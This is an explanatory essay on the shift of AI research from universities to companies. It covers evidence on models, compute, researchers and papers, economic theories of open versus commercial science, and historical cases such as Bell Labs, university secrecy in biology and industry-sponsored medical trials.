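# How the shift of AI research into corporate labs changes safety culture and openness

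## What has moved from universities to companies, and how far?

Universities and companies have both done research on artificial intelligence (AI) for decades. The research began to shift toward companies in the 2010s with deep learning, a way of training large networks of simple computing units on data. Deep learning works better with more data and computing power, and companies had more of both. A handful of companies now build nearly all of the most capable AI systems, control the computing power behind them and employ much of the talent, though universities still write most of the papers.

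The split matters for safety because outsiders judge an AI system mainly by what its builders publish, release or let them test, and the practice of publishing openly developed in universities.

### Terms

Academic research takes place in universities and similar bodies, where scientists largely choose their own questions and build their reputations by publishing. Industrial research takes place in companies, which own the results and can direct the work. A frontier AI company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, builds AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Training a model produces its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Companies that keep their weights private usually sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software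 send requests to the model and receive answers.

Before accepting a paper, journals and conferences ask other specialists to look for mistakes in it, a process called peer review. A preprint is a paper posted online without waiting for that review. Formal publication can lag by months or years, as Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) note in a study of AI preprints, and the field moves too fast for researchers to wait. An AI result described as "published" may therefore not have been peer reviewed.

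The term safety culture comes from nuclear power. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident and devoted a second report, *Safety Culture*, to it in 1991, according to the IAEA (1998). *Safety Culture* defines it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues, as an overriding priority, "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The report covers managers and individual staff as well as company policy, and its headings for managers include rewards and sanctions. By this definition, a company can have a thorough written safety policy and still have a poor safety culture, for instance if a manager who delays a launch over a worrying test result is less likely to be promoted.

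People often call an AI laboratory "open" or "closed" as if there were one door. There are at least six things it can release or withhold:

| What a developer can release | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|
| Paper | Learn the method and the results, and argue with them |
| Code | Repeat the training or the tests, if they have the data and the computing power |
| Training data | Look for errors, bias, private material, or test questions the model has already seen |
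| Model weights | Run the model themselves, study its insides, and alter it, which includes stripping out safeguards |
| Test results | See which dangerous abilities the developer looked for and what it found |
| Incident reports | Learn what went wrong in use, and check their own systems for the same fault |

Developers may release one part of a model and withhold another, and weights and code are the clearest case. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, covers 95 notable models from 2025. Weights that anyone may use without restriction were the second most common form of release, after API access. Yet 80 of the 95 models came without their training code, and only four had code that was fully open source. Outsiders can download many of these models but cannot retrace how the developers made them.

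Apertus, a language model from two Swiss technical universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, is among the more open models. In *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) note that its makers made the data and development process public along with the code and weights, but did not design it to compete with the frontier companies.

### The systems

In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (*Science*, 2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson measured the shift up to about 2021. They found that industry's share of the ten biggest AI models of each period rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. They also tracked who held the best score on 20 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, in areas such as image recognition and translation. Companies, alone or with university partners, held the lead 62% of the time before 2017 and 91%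 of the time from 2020.

The newer figures are based on a list of notable AI models kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. It selects models by hand because they advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or drew many citations. Of the 95 models on the list for 2025, Stanford HAI counts 87 from industry, five from collaborations between companies and universities, two from other bodies and one from academia.

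That makes industry's share 92%. The difference from 96% doesn't show a decline, because Ahmed and colleagues ranked models by size and Epoch AI does not. If anything, Epoch AI's criteria favor universities more, because a small but influential model can qualify, as one did. A hand-picked list could miss some obscure university models, but those are unlikely to be near the frontier.

Production within industry is also concentrated in a few companies. OpenAI (19 models), Google (12) and the Chinese company Alibaba (11) account for 42 of the 95. Universities also take part as partners, and Tsinghua University in Beijing contributed to four models.

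Companies have taken over the development of general-purpose systems. Stanford HAI's chapter on science reports that most models built for a particular science, such as chemistry or astronomy, still come from academic and government institutions. Weather and climate are an exception, where companies lead on large models.

### The computing power

Ahmed and colleagues found that in 2021 the average industry model for image classification had 29 times as many parameters (roughly, weights) as the average academic one. They used parameter count as a stand-in for computing power.

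Nobody can properly redo that calculation for today's leading models. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive systems. The 2025 list also includes only one purely academic model, so an academic average would mean little. Epoch AI can still estimate the total computation used in training from the hardware and how long it ran, or from a count of the arithmetic operations. When it can do neither, it compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose computation is known. These estimates have kept rising, and the highest are for industry models.

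Spending figures are also consistent with a shift to companies, although the totals are not directly comparable. In 2021 the US government's civilian agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI, while industry worldwide spent more than $340 billion. Google's parent company had spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone in 2019. Schneier and Sanders put the 2025 AI spending of four firms (Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) at $380 billion, with $650 billion expected for 2026. Much of that pays for data centres that serve customers, but company researchers draw on the same pool. Meanwhile, demand for graphics processors, the chips most used in AI, grew 25-fold from 2013 on Canada's national computing platform for academics, and in recent years the platform could meet about a fifth of it.

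For some purposes, this handicaps universities less than the ratios suggest. Stanford HAI reports that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, gets results comparable to those of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. "Comparable" is a little generous, since the survey's own chart shows Olmo 3 at 78% and Grok 4 at about 93% on the mathematics competition used as the example. Careful choice of training data closes a good part of the gap, but not all.

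Safety research may suffer more than these scores show. Ahmed and colleagues noted that some abilities and faults seem to appear or worsen only as models get large. A university group cannot study these abilities and faults if it cannot train or access a large model.

### The people

In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, sold Google a start-up that had grown out of his laboratory and joined the company with two of his graduate students. Ahmed and colleagues found that companies' hiring of AI faculty from US universities had risen eightfold since 2006. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went to industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020.

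Industry's share of new AI PhDs has since fallen. Stanford HAI, using a survey of departments in the United States and Canada, finds that it peaked at 77% in 2022 and dropped to 65% in 2024. The share fell because academia's intake rose from 79 to 145, while industry's barely changed, from 280 to 288. Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea of a "brain drain", and it does count against the simplest version, in which companies take an ever larger share of each year's graduates. But two years is a short period, and the counts don't show which graduates stayed in academia.

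In *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025) traced careers through OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly papers. Young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move from universities to companies, and their work tended to become less novel and less influential afterwards.

The study's researchers built a statistical model on data from nearly seven million papers. In it, people about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The two groups differ in both career stage and citations, so the figure does not show the effect of either alone. The study is good evidence about who moves, but the figure is a ratio of yearly chances and does not show how many people do. If an average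 veteran had a one in 10,000 chance of leaving next year (a made-up number), the highly cited early-career researcher's chance would be one in 100.

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) is the best source on how many researchers have moved. It matches people who published AI papers to US Census employment records, so it can follow them even after they stop publishing. Of the 42,000 AI researchers in the data, 48% worked in industry in 2001 and 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means any employer outside higher education, which can include nonprofit institutes, so the true share in companies is probably somewhat lower. The data also end before ChatGPT's release. The rise in moves out of academia came mainly from young researchers joining large, long-established firms.

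Researchers who moved permanently to industry then published 65% fewer papers a year than similar academics who changed jobs within academia, and took out more than six times as many patents. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) found the same drop in publishing in data on 150,000 computer scientists, and estimated that the public loses roughly 1,000 AI papers a year as a result.

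### The papers

A loss of a thousand papers is small compared with the total published. Stanford HAI counts about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. Among the 2024 publications with a known affiliation, academia produced 68%, government bodies 12% and industry 11.5%. In the United States, industry's share was about a quarter.

Academic institutions remained the largest source of AI papers through the surge that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Maganur and Kejriwal collected papers from the AI section of the preprint server arXiv and found 12,520 for 2021 and 44,832 for 2025. They used a language model to sort the papers by affiliation. In an early trial on 100 records that they checked by hand, the three models they tried were right 86% to 91% of the time, which is accurate enough to detect a large lead but not small differences.

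They also compared the number of joint papers by academics and company researchers with the number expected if authors teamed up at random. Joint papers fell well short in every major subfield. But people everywhere tend to write with colleagues who work nearby, so a shortfall against random pairing is weaker evidence of a divide than it sounds.

Companies look stronger when research is measured by citations rather than by number of papers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared leading US companies and universities in machine learning, the branch of AI that includes deep learning. Nearly all the major corporate laboratories published far fewer papers than universities, but their papers drew significantly more citations. Even so, papers with only university authors had made up a stable majority of each year's 100 most cited since 2010. Companies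 reached that group more often with university co-authors than alone.

The size of the shift depends a good deal on what is counted. Ahmed and colleagues found that 22% of papers at leading AI conferences had at least one company author in 2000, and 38% did in 2020. Akcigit and colleagues found that industry's share of US AI papers rose from 27% to 32% over roughly the same period, far less than its share of researchers did. These counts all miss company funding for papers with only university authors. They also group frontier companies with every other firm that employs an AI researcher.

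The most recent change is a drop in the number of highly cited papers produced by industry alone. Stanford HAI counted 17 among the 100 most cited AI papers of 2021 and 19 for 2022, but only six for 2024. Google's name was still on seven of the 2024 papers, so at least one was joint work with researchers outside industry. The 2024 ranking may still change as citations build up. But industry's share of notable models kept growing over the same years, so a drop this large probably means that companies are publishing less of their research worth citing, rather than doing less of it.

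## What do universities and companies reward in a researcher?

Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers published less after moving to industry, which suggests that the employer's rewards matter as well as the researcher's character. Sociologists and economists have a fairly detailed theory of those rewards, but much of the evidence for it concerns biologists, so applying it to AI takes some care.

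### Credit and profit

The classic account of academic values is more than 80 years old. Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, described four norms that scientists hold one another to:

- **Universalism:** scientists should judge a claim by the evidence, whoever makes it.
- **"Communism":** findings belong to everyone, and the discoverer keeps only the credit.
- **Disinterestedness:** the profession should keep its members' self-interest in check.
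- **Organised scepticism:** scientists should withhold belief until they have examined the evidence and the logic.

Secrecy breaks the second norm. Merton's example was Henry Cavendish, an English scientist who left important discoveries unpublished. Later writers admired his talent but faulted him for not sharing his work. Merton also thought that patents and commercial ownership directly conflicted with the norm. He cited an 1897 American court decision that allowed an inventor to withhold an invention from the public altogether.

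In discussing disinterestedness, Merton argued that fraud was rare in science because other experts checked the work, not because scientists were more honest than other people. A scientist's main audience can judge the work, whereas the clients of doctors and lawyers mostly can't judge what they get. Merton expected more abuse of expert authority where qualified peers could no longer check the work. By that reasoning, a company that announces results to customers and investors without giving other experts the means to check them has lost the most important safeguard against such abuse.

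Merton inferred the norms from what scientists wrote and from their indignation when someone broke them. These sources are decent evidence of what scientists approve of, but much weaker evidence of how they behave.

Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a new economics of science*, explained the difference between open science and commercial technology by rewards instead of values. In science, the credit goes to whoever publishes first. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996), in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, explained the reasons for this rule. An employer can't see how hard a scientist is thinking, and a year without results may mean laziness or bad luck, so it makes sense to reward discoveries. But a scientist who finishes second may have copied the first, so the first gets nearly all the credit. Universities reduce the risk to scientists by also paying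 them a salary, partly for teaching. Since scientists can claim credit only by publishing, the same reward leads them both to work hard and to share their results.

A firm makes money from an idea for as long as its rivals can't use it, so it relies on secrecy or patents. Barba Navaretti and colleagues argued that publication makes a result safer to build on, because other researchers can find mistakes, but that a firm has less need for rivals to check a discovery if it earns money. Their argument is overstated for faults that customers would notice, because those reduce the firm's sales. It is more convincing for faults that hurt people other than customers or take years to appear.

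Academic rewards can discourage both openness and replication. Scientists competing for credit hide unfinished work from their rivals. *For Money or Glory?*, a study of secrecy in universities, attributed the growth of secrecy there to scientific competition as well as commercial ties. Universities make it possible for scientists to check each other's results, but repeating someone else's experiment brings little reward. David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”*, compared research with coal mining: a second ton of coal sells for about as much as the first, but a second paper reporting the same result does not bring the same reward.

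### When should a firm take over?

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) argues that universities would add something even if firms could fully own every idea, because universities can promise scientists freedom and scientists will accept lower pay in return. The older economic case for public research is that firms spend too little on research when they can't keep the full benefit of their discoveries. That justifies subsidising research, but a government could just as well subsidise firms.

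In their model, an idea must pass through several stages before anyone can sell a product, and if any stage fails, there is no product. At each stage a scientist can take a practical approach, which may move the idea forward, or an alternative one, which the scientist may enjoy more but which does nothing for the product. A university lets the scientist choose. A firm insists on the practical approach, for instance by buying only the equipment that suits it. Scientists know this when they apply, so they ask firms for higher pay.

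Five quantities decide where a stage should take place:

- *p* is the chance that the practical approach succeeds.
- *α* is the chance that a free scientist would choose that approach anyway.
- *W* is the value of reaching the next stage or, at the last stage, the value of the product.
- *R* is the university salary, which just matches what the scientist could earn in another profession.
- *z* is the extra pay that would make up for having to take the less appealing approach.

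When a firm hires a scientist, neither side knows which approach the scientist will turn out to prefer. The scientist therefore asks for *z* multiplied by the chance of having to do the disliked work, which is 1 − *α*. With one scientist at work, the expected gain from a stage is:

University: *αpW* − *R*

Firm: *pW* − *R* − (1 − *α*)*z*

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves (1 − *α*)(*pW* − *z*). The firm does better when this is positive, that is, when

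*pW* > *z*

The formula reflects the fact that a firm's control matters only when the scientist would otherwise have worked on something the firm didn't want. In those cases, control gains the firm *pW* and costs it *z*.

*W* is smaller at earlier stages because more can still go wrong and more wages remain to be paid. If both universities and firms take part, universities should therefore handle the early stages and firms the late ones. Aghion and colleagues proved that this order holds even if the odds of success differ from stage to stage.

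### An example with three stages

In an invented example, each of three stages has a one in ten chance of success, and the finished product is worth $250 million. The university salary for a stage is $100,000. A scientist who is free to choose picks the practical approach half the time, and *z* is $300,000. A firm must therefore pay $100,000 plus half of $300,000, or $250,000. The calculation works backwards from the last stage, and the better of the two results at each stage becomes the value of success at the stage before.

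| Stage | Value of success (*W*) | *pW* | Expected gain in a firm | Expected gain in a university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $250 million | $25 million | $24.75 million | $12.4 million |
| 2 | $24.75 million | $2.475 million | $2.225 million | $1.1375 million |
| 1 | $2.225 million | $222,500 | −$27,500 | $11,250 |

Stages 2 and 3 belong in a firm. At stage 1, *pW* is below the $300,000 threshold, so a firm would lose money on average and would never begin. A university would make a small gain, even though its scientist spends half the time on work that doesn't help the product.

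Whether a stage belongs in a university or a firm depends heavily on how much the final product is worth. If it is worth $330 million instead, *pW* at stage 1 rises to $302,500 and all three stages belong in a firm. At an intermediate value of $300 million, a firm could expect to make $22,500 on the first stage, so it would buy the idea, even though a university could expect $36,250. Aghion and colleagues call this early privatisation, where the idea goes to a firm as soon as a firm will pay anything for it, which may be too soon.

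When one scientist works on each stage, early privatisation wastes money on wages but makes the product more likely to appear. That changes when several scientists can try independently, because a firm pays higher wages and so hires fewer of them. In an eight-stage example from Aghion and colleagues, the best arrangement keeps the first three stages in a university and gives the project a 7.8% chance of success. Privatising after the first stage lowers that chance to 4.4%. The example favours universities because it sets academic salaries at zero.

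In a second version of the model, the alternative approach sometimes opens up a new line of research. A firm ignores such lines if they are too far from a product to cover the higher wages it pays, while academics following their own interests will explore some of them. The expected value of the new lines is then added to *z* on the right-hand side of the condition, so it is worth leaving research in universities for longer. Aghion and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that firms stay on narrow paths, citing a study of 49 companies backed by venture capital. Only one changed its core business between its first business plan and the period after it went public. But a company can stay in one business and still do varied research.

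Real firms are less strict than those in the model. Aghion and colleagues mention 3M and Google, which let some employees spend a day a week on their own interests. Earlier, Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, also gave its researchers wide freedom. In a third version of the model, managers must spend effort to learn enough about a project to direct it. They make more effort as a product gets closer and the stakes rise, so scientists have less freedom. Because managers decide how much to interfere after they have hired the scientist, a firm's promise of freedom is less believable than a university's.

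### Harm and error

The model includes a product's value to its owner but not its harm to anyone else. Suppose the $330 million product in the example also did $80 million of damage to people who neither made it nor bought it. Its net value to society would be $250 million, and the first stage would again belong in a university. But a firm that didn't have to pay for the damage would still value the product at $330 million and take on all three stages. Academics in the model have no reason to avoid the damage either, because they follow their interests, which can include dangerous research.

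Aghion and colleagues also assume that everyone can tell whether a stage has succeeded. In their model, academics publish results so that other academics can build on them, and nobody needs to find mistakes. Real results are sometimes wrong, and a mistake at one stage can carry over into the next. The benefit of outside checking that Barba Navaretti and colleagues described would therefore add to the model's case for universities. This benefit would be largest where errors have serious consequences and the people who make them are slow to notice.

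### What do scientists give up?

The argument holds only if *z* is well above zero, meaning that scientists want freedom enough to accept lower pay for it. This is hard to test because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, so a simple comparison of salaries can hide the trade-off.

*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) compares job offers made to the same person. Stern surveyed biologists, many of them finishing postdoctoral posts, and found 66 who had received more than one research offer, 166 offers in all. Across the whole group, salaries were about the same whether or not a job allowed publication. But among offers to the same person, jobs that allowed publication paid about 25% less.

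Stern had usable salary data for only 123 offers. More than nine in ten offers allowed publication, so the main result depends on roughly a dozen offers, at most, that did not. When he left out university jobs, the salary difference shrank and was only marginally significant. A related result is more robust. Employers varied a lot in how strongly they encouraged publishing, and among non-academic jobs, those that encouraged it most paid about 20% less than those that encouraged it least.

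This evidence also doesn't match the model. Aghion and colleagues rely on Stern's study, but its 25% is the price of giving up publication, while *z* is the price of giving up control over how to do the research. A scientist could have either freedom without the other. Stern's evidence on control is weaker. Offers that let biologists continue their existing projects also paid less, but the difference was no longer significant once he accounted for the type of employer. When he asked people to rank their offers, only 16 of 53 ranked their best-paid offer highest for freedom to choose projects. With two or three offers each, about 20 would have done so by chance, so the rankings fit the model but are weak evidence for it.

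Balsmeier and Pellens (2016), in *How much does it cost to be a scientist?*, found an overall pay gap of 28% between universities and industry, in industry's favor. The gap fell to 13% after they accounted for differences between the people in each sector. About half of it therefore came from who chose an academic career.

An average can also hide large differences in how much researchers value publishing. For *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial jobs that differed only in the chance to publish. The answers varied widely. A substantial share cared little about publishing, and some seemed to regard it as a burden. Sauermann and Roach later surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates for *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014). Over a third of those most likely to go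 into industrial research would give up publishing without extra pay, while others would hardly give it up for any salary.

These are answers to hypothetical questions, and people may behave differently when offered a real contract. Stern studied real offers, but his sample was much smaller. Both findings can hold if the scientists who mind secrecy least go to the firms that require it. Aghion and colleagues similarly argued that studies of job offers miss scientists who would never work for a firm, so the observed pay gap understates what universities gain by offering freedom.

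A firm may therefore pay very little for secrecy, because it can hire people who don't care about publishing. But in both surveys, more able scientists put a higher price on publishing. (The 2014 survey measured ability by the candidates' own view of it and the standing of their university.) In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach concluded that firms are unlikely to attract top scientists without letting them publish.

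### Novelty and impact in AI research

If companies direct research toward products and academics follow their interests, their papers should differ. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020, grouping them by whether their authors worked in universities, companies or both.

Papers that company teams published in 2015 were 74% more likely than those of purely academic teams to be among the most cited 10% over the next five years. Liang and colleagues also examined a list of well-known language and vision models that had set performance records. For 2022, the list had 25 models from company teams and two from academic teams. A model needed at least 1,000 citations to be included, so the list would miss good work that few people had noticed.

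Academic teams did better on novelty, which Liang and colleagues measured by how unusually a paper's references combined earlier work. In 2020 the median score for academic teams was 2.8 times that for company teams. The differences in both impact and novelty remained after adjustment for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige. Mixed teams had the highest raw citation rates, but this advantage disappeared after adjustment for team size and field. Their work was also less novel than that of purely academic teams.

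This fits the version of the model in which free scientists open up new lines of research, but it is not strong evidence for it. An unusual set of references can reflect originality or confusion, and conference papers show only the research that companies chose to publish, which might have been less unusual than their private work.

The impact result also seems to conflict with the career study by Jurowetzki and colleagues, which found that researchers' work tended to become less influential after they moved to companies. However, Liang and colleagues compared teams, while the career study followed individuals. Companies recruit people who are already highly cited, so company papers could do well on average even if each recruit's influence declined. Both studies found less novelty in company research.

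### What the theory predicts for AI

Aghion and colleagues had drug development in mind, where early research may lead to a sale only after many years and many failures. In AI, the possible prize (*W*) is enormous, and some research ideas can go into a product soon after they work. A large prize and few remaining stages both favour firms, so the model predicts that companies will take over research that, in another field, would have stayed in universities.

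Access to computing power also favors companies. A professor who may study anything but can't get the processors to train a large model has less freedom in practice than in principle. Roach and Sauermann (2010) found in *A taste for science?* that PhD students who preferred industry cared more about salary and access to resources than those who preferred academia. For an AI researcher who wants to work on the largest models, a company may offer more of the desired work, and *z* could be close to zero. If so, *pW* > *z* holds at nearly every stage, and the university loses its wage advantage and is left mainly with the research lines that no company wants.

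The gap between salaries at AI companies and at universities is a poor measure of how much researchers mind restrictions on publishing. In the model, a firm pays extra only to make up for lost freedom. But AI companies are also competing with one another for scarce researchers, and would pay a lot even if they let everyone publish everything.

The surveys suggest that AI companies can restrict publication without losing most of their staff. Pressure to stay open will probably come mainly from the most sought-after researchers, who care more about publishing on average and can most easily leave. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) treats disclosure as a bargain between firms and their scientists. On that view, a company's openness probably depends partly on which side has more bargaining power. Openness could fall if rival companies all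 imposed similar limits, because researchers could no longer gain more freedom to publish by moving to a rival. Researchers will probably also have less freedom to choose topics as a laboratory's work gets closer to a product.

Companies have good reason to generously fund safety research that makes a model more reliable or stops it from embarrassing a customer, because that work has practical value to them. Research that is likely to give a company reason to delay or withdraw a product has little commercial value to that company. A university researcher could build a reputation on the same finding, but would need enough access to the model to make it.

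## What happened to openness when earlier sciences became commercial?

Other sciences went through a similar change before AI did. In the telephone, chemical and computer industries, large companies built laboratories that did basic research and published much of it. In biology and medicine, a lot of the research stayed in universities, but professors took money from companies, patented their discoveries and founded start-ups. Economists and medical researchers have measured what happened to openness in both cases.

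### Bell Labs and its patents

Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, is the best-known example of a company laboratory that operated rather like a university. Its scientists developed the transistor, the solar cell and information theory (the mathematics of sending messages), which Claude Shannon published in the company's journal in 1948. Four future Nobel laureates in physics were among the 6,000 people who worked there in 1950 (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*).

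AT&T, the monopoly that paid for this research, owned or controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of the local ones. Its telephone companies bought all their equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric. When Bell Labs opened in 1925, nobody knew which branch of science would improve telephones, but such a large company could expect to use some of what its scientists discovered. It could also publish with little risk, because a rival who read its papers still had little chance of taking its customers.

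Bell was less generous with its patents. In 1949 the US government sued, accusing the company of monopolising telephone equipment, partly by refusing to license patents to competitors. Other engineers could read about a Bell invention without having the right to make it. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. Bell had to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications. The decree covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents then in force. The government had originally wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T, but the Defense Department lobbied against it.

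Watzinger and colleagues counted how often other companies' later patents cited the Bell patents, and compared this with citations to similar patents that Bell didn't own. The decree increased citations to the Bell patents by 17% in its first five years, or about 1,000 citations. Start-ups and individual inventors cited them 32% more, and large, old companies only about 6% more.

None of the gain was in telecommunications, the industry the government was trying to open up. Bell's telephone companies still refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric hadn't made, so a free patent was little use to competitors. Watzinger and colleagues' 2020 journal version also reports a lasting increase in innovation, again only outside telecommunications.

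This is unusually good evidence, even though citations are a rough measure of innovation, because the decree changed who could use the patents without breaking up the company that owned them. The decree also led Bell itself to build less on its old patents, though this drop was smaller than the increase elsewhere. Bell's laboratory focused more on telephones, the only business the company still had.

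### Companies withdraw from science

AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984, after a second antitrust case. Around the same time, many other large companies were closing their laboratories, shrinking them or shifting them towards products. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi measured this change in *The decline of science in corporate R&D* by matching more than 4,000 publicly traded American companies to about 452,000 scientific papers, published between 1980 and 2006, that had at least one company author.

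Among companies that published at all, the average number of papers a year fell by about 60%, while the average number of patents roughly doubled. Much of the fall in papers came from new companies that did little science. But companies that had already been publishing in the early 1980s also cut their publishing by about 25% a decade. The decline was concentrated in the most influential journals and the most cited papers, and the number of minor papers hardly fell.

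IBM's output shows the change clearly:

| IBM | Early 1980s | 1992 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 594 (1981) | 1,212 | 602 |
| Patents | 384 (1980) | 853 | 3,626 |

In 1989 IBM began requiring its scientists to earn between a quarter and half of their reward "points" from patents. Patenting rose sharply, and minor technical disclosures fell.

A drop in papers could mean that companies did less research or that they kept more of it secret. Arora and colleagues think the drop mainly reflects less research. They estimate that for companies with established research programmes, each paper was associated with about $900,000 of stock market value in the 1980s and only about $295,000 by the end of the 1990s. Companies that bought other firms also stopped paying extra for a record of publication but kept paying for patents. If firms had only become more secretive, buyers should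 still have valued the scientists' ability.

That argument has a weakness. Arora and colleagues measure scientific ability by counting papers, which would be a worse guide to ability in a more secretive industry, so the price attached to papers could fall even if companies valued the ability as much as before. Spending data from the National Science Foundation give their conclusion some separate support. Research, as opposed to development, fell from 28% of corporate R&D spending in 1985 to 21% in 2009.

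The recent drop in AI companies' highly cited papers is different, because it probably reflects secrecy more than a retreat from research.

Drug companies were a partial exception to the decline. They published more papers overall, although they too published less in the most influential journals. Arora and colleagues describe how a company can both patent a discovery and publish it. The patent stops rivals from using the discovery, which makes publishing less risky.

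### Secrecy among university biologists

Commercial ties also affected scientists who stayed in universities. Blumenthal (1997) surveyed life scientists at the 50 American universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, and 2,167 replied. About 20% had delayed publishing a result by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Their reasons included allowing time to apply for a patent, protecting a scientific lead, and slowing the spread of results they didn't like. About 9% had refused to share results with another university scientist.

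Eric Campbell led another survey in 2000, which HealthDay's *Selfish Science* (2002) describes. It asked about requests for the data or materials behind published papers, which other scientists would need to check the work. Colleagues turned down only about 10% of these requests, but geneticists made about nine each over three years, and 47% of them met at least one refusal. 28% of the geneticists said a refusal had left them unable to confirm a published result, and 21% had abandoned a line of research.

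The team repeated the survey in 2013. In all three surveys, a scientist's own commercial activity, such as licensing a patent, predicted secrecy better than company funding did:

| Survey | Company funding or research ties | Scientist's own commercial activity |
|---|---|---|
| 1997, delayed publication | Slightly more delay (odds ratio 1.34) | Much more delay (3.15) |
| 1997, refusal to share | Not among the reported predictors | More refusal (2.45) |
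| 2000, refusal of requests | No difference | More refusal |
| 2013, refusal of requests | No difference | More refusal |

An odds ratio compares the odds of something happening in two groups. If 15 in 100 scientists with no commercial ties delayed a paper, an odds ratio of 1.34 would mean that about 19 in 100 scientists with such ties did, and a ratio of 3.15 would mean about 36 in 100.

Accounts of the 2000 survey differ on company funding. A hospital press release, Medical Xpress' *New methods, requirements have changed data sharing among life science researchers* (2015), includes it among the predictors of secrecy that year. Campbell told HealthDay at the time that company funding was associated with delays in publishing but not with refusals to share, which may explain the difference. However, *What Drives Academic Data Sharing?* cites a German survey in which life scientists with industry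 funding were more likely to refuse requests for materials.

None of these surveys can show that commerce made scientists secretive, because a scientist with a valuable discovery has more reason both to license it and to guard it. Scientists also had academic reasons for refusing requests. In 2000, 80% of the geneticists who had turned down a request said that complying would take too much time, and 64% wanted to protect a junior colleague's chance to publish.

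By 2013 scientists were sharing more, because journals and funders had changed their rules. The NIH required data-sharing plans, and 44% of respondents to a 2013 survey said a journal had made them submit detailed data and methods. Respondents made an average of 15 requests for data or materials, up from 8.4 in 2000, and sent more than half of them to public repositories rather than to other scientists. Individual scientists refused requests at nearly the same rate as in 2000. The survey's response rate fell from 62% in 2000 to 39% in 2013, so small differences between the two years mean little.

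### The mice

Two agreements between the NIH and the chemical company DuPont in the late 1990s made it possible to find out whether restrictions on access change what scientists study, which surveys can't easily show.

DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering laboratory mice. "Onco" mice are prone to cancer. Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues explain that Cre-lox mice let scientists switch on a gene in chosen types of cell. University researchers initially needed costly licences and had to report their progress to DuPont every year. Under later agreements, they filled out a one-page form and paid a small fee, according to the American Economic Association.

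*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) tracks citations to the papers that introduced particular mice, before and after the agreements, and compares them with citations to papers on mice that the agreements didn't cover. Anything that affected mouse research as a whole, such as a rise in funding, should have affected both groups, so the difference between the two groups' changes in citations is a reasonable estimate of the effect of easier access.

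Citations to the papers on the newly accessible mice rose significantly. Much of the increase came from scientists and institutions that had not cited those papers before, and from work on new topics or in new journals. Murray and colleagues also found that scientists created no fewer new mice once the old ones became easier to get, so the change did not seem to discourage invention.

Two of the economists, Philippe Aghion and Mathias Dewatripont, had helped build the model in which free academics open new lines of research, and the findings about the mice fit it well. But the people who gained access to the mice were already academics, so the study shows what happens when a company relaxes its control over a research tool and doesn't compare university scientists with company scientists.

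### How a result can be biased without fraud

A company can also mislead while publishing a lot of research. The best evidence comes from medicine, where companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies.

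| Compared with other studies, company-sponsored studies | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Found that the product worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Drew a favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Had favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Had conclusions that matched their results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The figure for harms comes from only four papers and is too uncertain to show a difference.

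The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard quality checks, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Cochrane therefore concluded that the usual checks miss whatever biases the results. A press release about the review, Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), lists parts of a study that a sponsor could influence, including the question, the design, the analysis and the wording of the conclusions.

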